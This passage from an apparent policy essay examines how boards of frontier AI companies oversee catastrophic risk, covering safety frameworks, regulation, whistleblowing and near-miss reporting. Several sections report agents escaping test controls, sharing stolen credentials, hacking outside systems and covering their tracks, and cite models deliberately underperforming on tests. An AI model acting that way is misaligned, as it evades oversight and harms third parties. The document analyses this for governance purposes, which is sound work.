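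Meta's framework assigns decisions to a leadership team and commits the company to stop developing a model if the company can't reduce a catastrophic risk enough. The commitment applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" the disaster, so a danger already posed by a competitor's model might not count. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive and chair, controls most of its shareholder votes, so he could eventually replace directors who disagreed with him about a release.

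xAI has been part of SpaceX since February 2026, so a single group's directors are responsible for rockets, satellites and the Grok models. Elon Musk controls most of SpaceX's votes. SpaceX has been registered in Texas since 2024, which also puts its directors outside the Delaware case law on oversight.

| Company | Who decides on a release | Directors' role in the framework | Score for a board risk committee |
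|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Senior executives, advised by a staff group | A committee reviews decisions and can delay a release | 90% |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board receives reports and approves changes to the policy | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" | Unclear | 10% or less |
| Meta | A leadership team | Little or nothing | 10% or less |
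| xAI | Vague | Little or nothing | 10% or less |

The scores in the last column come from Stelling and colleagues, who graded the companies' 2025 documents.

In Ocasio's terms, the directors of a large group receive warnings about AI through the same crowded channels as everything else. At OpenAI and Anthropic, AI is the whole business, so a safety report competes with fewer subjects. But a large group has experienced auditors, and a company worth more than $1 trillion has far more to lose from a $1 trillion disaster than the $50 billion company in the earlier example. Its shareholders should therefore be much more willing to pay for a precaution, but the directors can act on that incentive only if someone brings the danger to their attention.

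### Grading the written commitments

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish one. They used 65 criteria taken from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. On each criterion, 0% means that the framework doesn't mention the subject, 25% that it covers it in part, and 90% that it covers it comprehensively. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas, including governance. Two researchers scored the frameworks, and two others reviewed the scores.

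The median company scored 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest with 8%. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored 90% on oversight by a board risk committee, Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine companies each scored 10% or less.

Governance also had the widest gap between typical and best practice. The median score was 20%, but a company that copied the best-scoring commitment on every governance criterion would get 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could take much of this from other industries, which have used risk committees and internal auditors for decades. If they are right, directors can improve governance without waiting for new research, whereas good ways to measure some of the dangers may not exist yet.

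Two of the other gaps affect how much directors can learn without relying on the executives in charge of a model. Eight of the twelve companies scored 0% for having an executive whose job is risk. Seven scored 0% for involving internal auditors, who at other large companies check managers' reports and can usually speak directly to the board. Going by the framework, a director at one of these companies might have no employee to ask except the people who want to release the model.

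The committee scores are an imperfect measure of attention. Anthropic scored low because its policy assigned no committee to catastrophic risk, but its whole board received the reports, and seven directors may pay more attention to a report than a committee of four would. Because of the trust, Anthropic scored 75% on a separate criterion, oversight by a body outside the board, on which ten companies scored zero. Companies also earn points just for having a committee. Boeing's reformed board, with its safety committee and regular reports, would probably have scored very well in the months before the door plug blew out.

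A bigger limitation is that the grades measure written commitments, not conduct. A company could score well and then break its promises, or it could have careful directors and would still score badly if its framework were short. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without the model card (a document describing the model's tests) that its framework had led people to expect. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge all this, and also that scoring required judgement and that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. They argue that a low score still matters because outsiders can hold a company only to what it has written down.

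#### Later revisions

Frameworks also change, and the scores describe them as of 2025. In August of that year, xAI replaced several firm commitments with wording such as "may" and dropped a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. These changes lowered xAI's scores, and Stelling and colleagues saw no clear justification for them.

Anthropic published the third version of its policy in February 2026, after the researchers had finished scoring. It removed the company's promise to pause development regardless of what competitors did, though the company explained its reasons at length. The previous version required the board to approve changes to the policy, so the directors probably made this decision themselves. A board with real authority over a safety framework can use it to weaken the framework. That may be right, for instance if a careful company's pause would only let a careless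 one take the lead, but a score can't show whether the directors tested that argument.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes a section on who is responsible for managing risk. According to OpenAI (2026), it shows how the company's practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union, while the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation.

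### What the law asks of directors

The European Union's AI Act makes developers of the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security promise to assign clear responsibility for these risks at every level of the company. The Code calls for oversight by a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or by another suitable independent body. It also calls for directors to check whether the people managing the risks have enough staff and money, much as New York's cyber security rule does for banks.

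Of the new AI rules, this comes closest to prescribing how a board should organise itself. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act but can show compliance in another way. Alphabet could probably satisfy the Code by giving the task to its audit committee, which already has many others. The Code can therefore get directors assigned to the subject more easily than it can get them to spend time on it.

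California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and describe the internal governance practices that ensure they follow it, but they don't have to give the board a role. As Stelling and colleagues note, a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is still unclear what counts as a violation. Large developers have at least $500 million in yearly revenue under the law, so the fine for one violation is at most 0.2% of a company's yearly revenue.

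A less prominent part of SB 53 may do more to inform directors. Large developers must give employees who work on catastrophic risk an anonymous way to report dangers, and must share the reports and the company's responses with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. They don't share a report with any director or officer it accuses. A rule like this would have made it harder for Boeing's managers to keep employees' complaints about the 737 MAX from the board. Directors could no longer claim they hadn't been told of the reported dangers, though they could still skim the reports, as some British directors do with the risk register.

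New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments brought it close to the Californian law. From January 2027, developers will have to publish a framework and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The act creates an office for this work in the Department of Financial Services, which wrote the cyber security duties for bank boards. The act doesn't place comparable duties on the directors of AI companies. The department has more experience than most regulators of writing such duties, so it could be well placed to propose them for AI boards later.

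### Boards of ordinary companies

Most large companies use AI rather than build it, and their boards have been slower to document oversight of AI than their lawyers have been to disclose its risks. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed at least one material AI risk in their 2025 annual reports, up from 12% in 2023. The most common concern was damage to reputation.

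In a 2025 survey by the National Association of Corporate Directors, about 62% of directors said their full board set aside time to discuss AI, but only 27% said the board had added AI to a committee's charter. The two surveys cover different companies, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but companies seem to have changed their risk disclosures first, before their boards discussed AI and then assigned formal responsibility for it.

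It makes sense that companies mention AI in their annual reports before they add it to a board committee's charter. A lawyer can add a paragraph about AI to the report with little risk, because a warning helps protect the company if something goes wrong. Changing a charter commits particular directors to the subject every year, and they may reasonably want to know what they would be checking. Fortune 100 companies have moved faster than smaller ones.

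When directors discuss AI, they may be discussing ordinary business risks rather than catastrophes. A retailer's board has good reason to ask whether a chatbot will insult customers, whether staff are pasting secrets into chatbots, and whether competitors are benefiting more from AI. Shareholder proposals about AI mostly concern similar harms. None of this prepares a board to ask whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and most companies don't need to ask. Surveys of boards in general are therefore a poor guide to the few that need to.

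### The board that dismissed its chief executive

OpenAI's structure faced its hardest test before the Safety and Security Committee existed. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six board members, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, made the decision without the other two, Altman and the chair, Greg Brockman. They had the formal authority to do so because the board controlled the business and investors had no vote.

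The decision lasted five days. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Altman returned as chief executive, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. Silicon UK reported that he regained his board seat the following March.

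People disagree about whether safety had anything to do with OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for the new board and concluded that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions, and that the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. These accounts are compatible, because directors who can't rely on what the chief executive tells them can't oversee safety, even if no particular product has alarmed them.

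The episode is better evidence about the limits of a board's power than about its attention. The staff had something close to a veto because they could leave together, and the company would have struggled to replace several hundred researchers whom competitors would hire within a day. Many also had shares whose value depended on the company's success. The board gave the public and its own employees almost no explanation, which made it hard for anyone to take its side. A committee that halted a release today would need to persuade the staff as well as outvote the executives.

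The 2025 conditions put the directors in a stronger legal position than they had in 2023, because two attorneys general now have an interest in defending the committee. The conditions don't stop employees from leaving, however. The directors might also be in a stronger position if they were delaying one model for a stated reason, because that would threaten the value of employees' shares much less than dismissing the chief executive did.

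### The dismissal of three safety researchers

The second test was whether warnings reach the board. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and that OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident independently.

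OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. It told Forlini (2026), for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three, but did not connect the dismissals to METR or the break-in. It has not published details of its findings.

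In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking information to the press and say they don't believe they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says she had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and, when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, reported it within minutes.

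Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models "monitorable", meaning people can still detect bad behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. He says he did this in discussion with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Companies do have secrets to protect, including some that could be dangerous if disclosed, and OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing those secrets or violating the employees' privacy. But the researchers have given specific explanations, and OpenAI has not publicly answered them point by point. Both sides could also be partly right, since an employee can break a rule that managers seldom enforce.

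The effect on other employees is the same whoever is right. Korbak and colleagues argue that if people can be fired for conduct that was normal a month earlier, everyone has to guess what is allowed. Some people will then say less, both to colleagues and to outsiders. A board that relies on staff to bring it bad news would lose information, and its directors might not notice, because the reports they still received would look complete.

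OpenAI dismissed two researchers in the spring of 2024 for allegedly leaking information, Silicon UK reported. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later said the company had also objected to his giving directors a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal. In 2025, Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 90% for encouraging staff to speak up. They gave OpenAI 25% because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but did not promise to protect whistleblowers from retaliation.

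SB 53 now forbids retaliation against employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the authority to deal with it. The law doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR, so an employee whose job includes talking to evaluators may have less protection for those conversations than for a formal complaint.

The researchers addressed their letter first to the Safety and Security Committee, along with the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory body. They asked OpenAI to keep working with outside assessors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and set clear rules for staff who deal with outside organisations. The committee seems not to have replied in public, and its role in the dismissals, if it had one, is unknown. It may have reviewed the case privately. It had the authority to ask for the investigators'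 findings, and good reason to, because it was responsible for safety practices across the company and management had just removed two people who had investigated the company's most serious incident.

OpenAI has continued outside assessment, which the researchers had feared it might abandon. In November it announced *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, in which METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The published protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and the publication of findings. When Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks, none of the twelve companies had promised to let outside evaluators report without interference.

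The assessors neither built the product nor answer to those who did, so they could give the committee an independent technical opinion, which non-expert boards in other industries have lacked. That would depend on directors helping to choose what the assessors examine and hearing the assessors present their findings before management summarises them.

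## Which triggers could work for frontier AI?

Accidents, rules, lawsuits, insurers and investors have each made some boards attend to a danger, but only under certain conditions. Frontier AI meets some of these conditions but not others. An accident must be visible, and the company must survive it. Rules need a regulator who can check compliance, and lawsuits need a legal duty. Insurers must be able to price the loss, and investors need enough votes to worry directors.

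### What each trigger needs

Other industries became safer by learning from accidents. Stelling and colleagues give several reasons why AI companies may be unable to do the same. Some harms could be irreversible or global. Models may become dangerous before anyone has built adequate safeguards, and a capable model might conceal its abilities during tests. Competition also rewards companies for moving quickly.

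Smaller accidents are more useful triggers. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the public learned of it within days and OpenAI survived. Sabin reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026) that the company paused some of its model work and delayed the release of Astra. If concern fades as quickly as it did among managers near hurricanes, most of it will be gone by mid-2028.

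Regulators can only partly check what AI companies do. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (*Trust but Verify*, 2026) describe California's approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while the government verifies their claims. They think the state still needs better ways to evaluate models and fuller information on serious incidents.

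The Hugging Face break-in supports them. California said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, its frontier AI law (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI itself asked the state in August to expand the law's safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In November the state released its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). At the federal level, neither of the two agencies best placed to collect reports of AI incidents has a mandate to demand them (Mehta, 2026, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*).

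Delaware's oversight cases give directors a reason to set up a reporting system, and victims can also sue the company for negligence. Kierans and colleagues point out that American courts judge companies by what was reasonable, not just by what was common. In 1932, a court found a tugboat's owners at fault for not having a working radio receiver, although most tugboats had none, because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. A developer might therefore be negligent for omitting a cheap precaution that all its competitors also omit. But victims can sue only after the harm, and the company can pay no more than it is worth.

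Some proposals would reduce the threat of lawsuits in return for regular checks. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) suggests that governments authorise private bodies to certify developers who volunteer, and that certified developers gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This could be a good exchange for disasters too large for any company to pay for, because certifiers would check developers every year, while a lawsuit comes only after the harm. But the certifiers would have to be strict, and Ball wants several of them to compete, which gives developers a reason to pick the most lenient, though he includes safeguards against this.

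Insurers have no past claims from which to price an AI catastrophe. Mehta proposes a measure that could partly make up for this. It multiplies the computing power used to train a model by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how autonomously the model can act and one for how many systems and users it can affect. A model with half the maximum autonomy and a tenth of the maximum reach would get a score equal to a twentieth of the computing power used to train it. Directors could use the score to compare models, but an insurer could not turn it into a premium because it estimates neither the probability of a catastrophe nor its cost in dollars.

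The condition that frontier AI most often lacks is voters with both the power and the motive to press boards about catastrophic risk. Founders can outvote other shareholders at Meta and Alphabet, private companies hold no public shareholder votes, and many investors gain more from speed than from caution. The main exceptions are the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust, which can choose directors and do not seek a profit.

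| Trigger | What it needs | Does frontier AI supply it? | Likely effect before a first catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | Visible accidents that companies survive | Small ones, yes | Strong but probably brief |
| Rules | A regulator able to check | Partly | Moderate, and larger if reports must cover near misses |
| Lawsuits | A legal duty | Partly | Boards set up committees and reports, but have little reason to go further |
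| Insurers | Losses they can price | Not for catastrophes | Small unless governments require cover |
| Investors | Owners with votes | Rarely | Small, except where a foundation or trust chooses directors |

The last column is a judgement based on other industries, since nobody has measured these effects at AI companies. Accidents rate highest, but nobody wants to wait for one to get boards' attention.

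### Five companies and their near misses

Suppose five companies each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, independently of the others. These numbers are invented, and the true ones could be far higher or lower. The chance that all five avoid a catastrophe for ten years is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times, or 36%. If only a catastrophe gets boards' attention, there is a 64% chance that they will start attending to the risk within ten years, after the harm is done.

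Now suppose that near misses are twenty times as common, so that each company averages 0.4 a year, and that they arrive at random. A company that knows only about its own then has a 33% chance (1 − e^(−0.4)) of learning of at least one in a year. The five together average two a year, so a company that hears about all of them has an 86% chance. Its average wait for a first warning falls from two and a half years to six months.

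Sharing near-miss reports also makes a company more likely to get a warning before the industry's first catastrophe. One company has 0.4 near misses a year, and the whole industry has about 0.1 catastrophes a year, so the chance that the first catastrophe comes before a given company's first near miss is 20%. If the companies share reports, that chance drops to about 5%.

These gains depend on staff recognising near misses when they happen. If staff recognise only some, the chance that a board hears of at least one in a year drops quickly.

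| Share of near misses that staff recognise | One company alone | Five companies sharing |
|---|---|---|
| All | 33% | 86% |
| One in four | 10% | 39% |
| One in ten | 4% | 18% |

The bottom row also shows what would happen if staff recognised every near miss but near misses were only twice as common as catastrophes. Nobody knows the true ratio for AI. It probably differs between dangers, since a model may escape its test environment many times before it causes a disaster, while a terrorist who uses a model to make a pathogen may give no warning.

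Near misses might also come in clusters. If one flaw affected every company's models and caused ten near misses at a time, the average of two a year would mean one cluster every five years. The chance of a warning in any given year would then be 18%, even with perfect sharing.

A warning is also useful only if it resembles the later disaster and directors respond to it. BP's directors had good figures on falls and other personal injuries, but these were little help in judging the risk of explosions. If boards did respond, and halved the yearly risk at every company, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years would fall from 64% to about 40%, which is a large gain but still a risk that no regulator would accept from an airline.

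### The warnings before the break-in

The Hugging Face incident shows how hard recognition can be. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's disclosures to reconstruct the 64 days between when the company first observed trouble and when it shut down the last model involved.

On 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the message board and decided that the test did not need to stop. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, including stolen credentials. On 5 July another alert revealed that agents had gained administrator-level control of the software hosting the message board. OpenAI made partial fixes and resumed the tests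 two days later. Between 10 and 13 July, 700 of the agents took part in the break-in.

According to Sabin, OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the agents' behaviour was foreseeable, and that talk of "rogue" agents distracts investigators from managers' decisions. But they knew the outcome when they assembled the timeline. Outsiders don't know how many similar alerts the same staff had correctly dismissed, and there seems to be no public account of when OpenAI's directors first heard of these events.

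The sequence still fits what Dillon and Tinsley found in their experiments. Staff saw three times that agents had got past a control, and each time nothing terrible had happened yet. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the agents also tried to cover their tracks. That made the incidents harder to recognize than a near-collision between aircraft.

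The events after OpenAI's disclosure are the best evidence for sharing reports. Two days later, on 23 July, Anthropic began to review records of its own cyber security tests, as Alspach reported in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (2026). It found that its models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. In one case, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded. Meta later disclosed a similar event. Anthropic already had the evidence in its files, but OpenAI's report gave it a reason to look, which in the example's terms raised the share of near misses it recognised.

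Companies can get that benefit even when near misses aren't independent. If the same flaw affects every company, the others can learn from one company's report what to search for. The example may therefore understate the value of sharing when companies have a flaw in common, which is where sharing seemed least valuable.

### What companies would have to report

Sharing near misses requires a definition that staff can apply under pressure. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) finds that American nuclear and transport regulators define reportable incidents with clear criteria, which include some malfunctions that hurt nobody, and proposes doing the same for AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) turns the idea into a checklist for comparing official arrangements, including whether reporting explicitly covers near misses, whether institutions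 share what they receive, and whether officials have published records of handling real incidents. California's law seems to have missed the most instructive AI incident so far, so coverage of near misses is probably the first thing to fix.

Companies also have a reason not to report incidents, because each report gives investigators evidence. After the Hugging Face break-in, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general opened inquiries. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis argues that the EU should follow aviation by separating incident reports from liability and giving investigations to an independent authority. This conflicts with using lawsuits as a trigger, because directors have less to fear from ignoring a report that nobody can use in court. A compromise would protect the report but leave the conduct it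 describes open to investigation, as long as investigators could find other evidence.

Competition law is another obstacle. Ball notes that AI companies risk breaching antitrust law if they share safety information directly, and that a government or private intermediary could pass the information between them.

Frequent reports could also lose their effect. Companies near hurricanes raised their cash reserves after the first two storms but not after later ones, and directors who read about two near misses a year may come to regard them as normal. A board needs another way to make sure that a warning leads to a decision.

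### Thresholds that send a report to the board

A company could decide in advance what staff must do when a test or an alarm gives a certain result. For example, if an agent reached the internet without permission during a test, staff would have to stop the test and tell the board's safety committee within 24 hours. The directors would hear about it even if there had been no accident and no executive had judged that it deserved their time. Under a rule like this, the decision of 27 June would not have been left to the staff on call. Mehta notes that discovering a risk is not the same as acting on it, and proposes declaring in advance certain test results that would immediately trigger tighter controls.

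Most companies' thresholds are too vague to work as triggers. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, and found words such as "severe" with no measurable condition attached. Most also scored near zero for looking for dangers that nobody has yet identified, which no threshold can cover. Mehta cites evidence that models can deliberately do badly on tests they recognise, so a reassuring result may be false.

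False alarms matter too. Suppose that 2% of model versions are dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of these but also 10% of the safe ones. Of 1,000 versions, it would flag 18 dangerous ones and 98 safe ones. If every flag led to a board report, only about one report in six would concern a dangerous version. Whether directors could tolerate this depends on how often staff run the test. A company that tested only its major releases, about one every 110 days, would send its board a report every two or three years, which directors could easily handle. But Ball observes that developers now update their models almost weekly. Testing every update would produce about six reports a year, five of them false alarms, and directors might learn to ignore the reports.

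### Internal audit

Banks and listed companies routinely have internal auditors, who report to the board instead of to managers. Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that AI companies should have them too, because auditors could find weak practices, give directors a more accurate picture, and act as a trusted contact for whistleblowers.

His most persuasive example concerns safety frameworks. Pausing a model because its safeguards are inadequate would be extremely expensive, so everyone involved has a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. Auditors could attend the meetings, interview staff and read the documents to see whether the company was applying its framework seriously or only completing the formal steps.

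They could also re-examine decisions that staff had already made. Suppose that monitoring tools raise 1,000 alerts in three months and staff close them all. If staff were wrong about one in twenty, an auditor who checked 100 at random would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one mistake. If staff were wrong about only one of the 1,000, the auditor would have a 10% chance of finding it. Such audits would therefore probably expose careless habits but miss a single crucial error.

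Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, divide internal auditing into three levels: a model's dangerous abilities, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), and the way people make and escalate decisions. Checking the model gives the most direct evidence, but it costs the most, can delay a release and goes out of date fastest. Checking decisions is cheap, and the results stay valid for longer because companies seldom change how they decide. A yearly audit would miss about three major releases, so it seems sensible to check decisions yearly and models more often.

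Schuett admits that internal audit adds friction, and that executives often find informal ways to influence formally independent auditors. Few people understand both auditing and AI. The studies he cites link internal audit to stronger controls and less fraud, but they cover ordinary companies and don't show that it prevents catastrophes. Gomez and colleagues favour a chief auditor inside the company who brings in outside specialists, which would ease the skills shortage without giving every specialist access to the company's secrets.

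### Staff, experts and outside evaluators

Safety staff usually know about a problem first. At OpenAI, an internal team saw agents on the open internet more than six weeks before the break-in. If such a team could write to the safety committee directly, no executive could soften the message. But the team would still have to decide that the problem was worth reporting, and its members would still work for the executives they had bypassed. OpenAI denies that it dismissed three safety researchers in October for speaking out, but other staff can't be sure that's true. A board could reduce their fear of dismissal by requiring its own consent before managers dismiss anyone who has reported a problem to it.

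Directors also need to understand what they are told. An expert director could have asked on 27 June what else the agents on the message board had learned. The main weakness is that suitable experts are scarce. People who know frontier models well tend to work for a developer, own shares in one or advise a government, so many have a conflict of interest. Experts who left the industry to avoid that conflict may be out of date within a year or two.

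The value of outside evaluators depends on what the company lets them see. Mehta suggests weighting each hour of testing by the tester's access, from 1 for access to the model's internal workings down to 0.2 for the access an ordinary customer has. A thousand hours of testing with customer-level access would count as 200. He calls these weights placeholders, but a board could use the idea to avoid overrating a large number of hours done with little access.

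Evaluators also answer only the questions they are asked. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident, but acknowledged that their report did not cover the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. Directors would want to know about all three. If the safety committee had set the terms, it could have included them or hired someone else to cover them. An evaluator that wants to be hired again also has a reason to please the executives who hired it.

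*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that outside auditors check not only whether safety policies exist but also whether a company's culture seeks out hidden weaknesses before they cause an incident. An auditor could ask for the last ten near misses that staff reported and what the company changed after each one. A company with no examples probably had near misses that it failed to notice.

### Rehearsed disasters

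Directors who have never seen a catastrophe could rehearse one. The students in Haifa underweighted rare events partly because most had seen them too rarely, and a rehearsal adds an imaginary case to a director's experience. Unlike reading about a risk, it also tests the company's arrangements.

The events of summer 2026 would make a good script for a board exercise. A facilitator could give directors the alert of 27 June, ask what they would do, and then give them the alert of 5 July. The facilitator could also ask who had the authority to stop the test and how the directors would have found out about it. Directors would probably want to know why OpenAI did not shut down its research models until 23 July, when it had confirmed on 20 July that its models were involved in the break-in.

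However, people can rehearse only what they can imagine, and the first AI catastrophe may be one they did not imagine. An executive who wrote the script might also choose a crisis that the company would handle well. Mehta plans to test his proposals with exercises in which one team attacks and another defends, but no study seems to have measured whether rehearsals change what boards later do. A rehearsal's vividness may also fade, as the memory of a storm does, so a board would have to repeat the exercise.

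No single substitute is strong enough to rely on, but some make up for the weaknesses of others. A threshold works even if staff are afraid to speak, and staff can report a danger that no threshold covers. An auditor can check whether thresholds are being applied and whether staff are reporting dangers. Combining arrangements that all depend on the same executive would add much less.

### Can a board protect outsiders?

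A sceptic could accept all this and still object that directors who fully understood the danger might choose to take the risk. Directors serve the company's shareholders, and the victims of an AI catastrophe would mostly be other people.

The earlier example of a $1 trillion disaster shows that this is partly right. The precaution was worth $5 billion to society but only $250 million to shareholders, so a board that cared only about shareholders should pay no more than $250 million for it. Getting the board to attend to the risk can be enough if the precaution costs less than that. If it costs between $250 million and $5 billion, society would still benefit from it, but someone has to change the directors' duties or the company's costs before the board will buy it.

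Many useful precautions are cheap. Stopping one test on 27 June would probably have cost OpenAI far less than the paused work, delayed model and investigations that followed. The test continued because the people who knew about the problem underestimated it, not because shareholders' interests conflicted with the public's. Better oversight could correct that kind of mistake.

The expensive precautions need outside pressure. Delaware has already told OpenAI's directors to put the company's mission before shareholders' interests on safety and security. Kierans and colleagues suggest another approach from nuclear power, where an operator with inadequate security remains liable for harm that third parties cause. Under the same rule, an AI company with inadequate security would have to pay if someone stole its model and caused harm with it, though never more than the company was worth. Regulating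 whole companies instead of single models, as Ball proposes, would also help because it would cover internal research and safety practices.

Boards therefore cannot replace regulation, but regulators depend on them more than the objection implies. A regulator can collect only the information a company has, and companies tend not to produce information about dangers their directors never ask about.

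### Do the lessons transfer?

The other common objection is that AI is too different from aviation, nuclear power or cyber security. Airliners change slowly, their makers know how they work, and crashes are frequent enough to study, whereas AI models change every few months, nobody fully understands them, and an agent may hide what it has done. *Beyond Training* cites a review of how governments have handled nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, which found partial lessons in each but no complete template. Critics of the nuclear comparison add that nuclear weapons, unlike AI, are centrally controlled and have clear physical limits.

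Other researchers are more hopeful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers who study safety regulation within countries are optimistic about adapting proven methods, such as making developers show that a risk is below a fixed level before they proceed. Kierans and colleagues, who compare AI with nuclear reactors instead of weapons, would choose a different model for each kind of harm. They also describe how Rismani and colleagues tested hazard-analysis methods from aviation and medical devices on machine learning. The methods revealed hazards, but they worked only if people kept monitoring the system after its release.

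The objection applies most strongly to lessons that depend on the technology. Airlines learned from near misses in categories that had already caused crashes, and AI has no such categories for its worst dangers. The electricity company's random check of its poles has no equivalent for a model that might deceive its testers. Estimates of how long boards stay attentive after an accident may not transfer either, since AI companies could have serious incidents every few months, while a given county might go decades without a hurricane.

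It is much weaker against lessons about directors. The directors of an AI company also have a few hundred hours a year, read papers that executives prepare, and find it hard to question a specialist. Nothing about AI makes those problems smaller, and the speed of the technology probably makes them worse. At OpenAI last summer, staff saw warnings, judged them tolerable and carried on, as NASA's engineers did with damaged seals. One case can't prove that the pattern is general, but anyone who argues that AI boards will behave differently from Boeing's needs to explain why.
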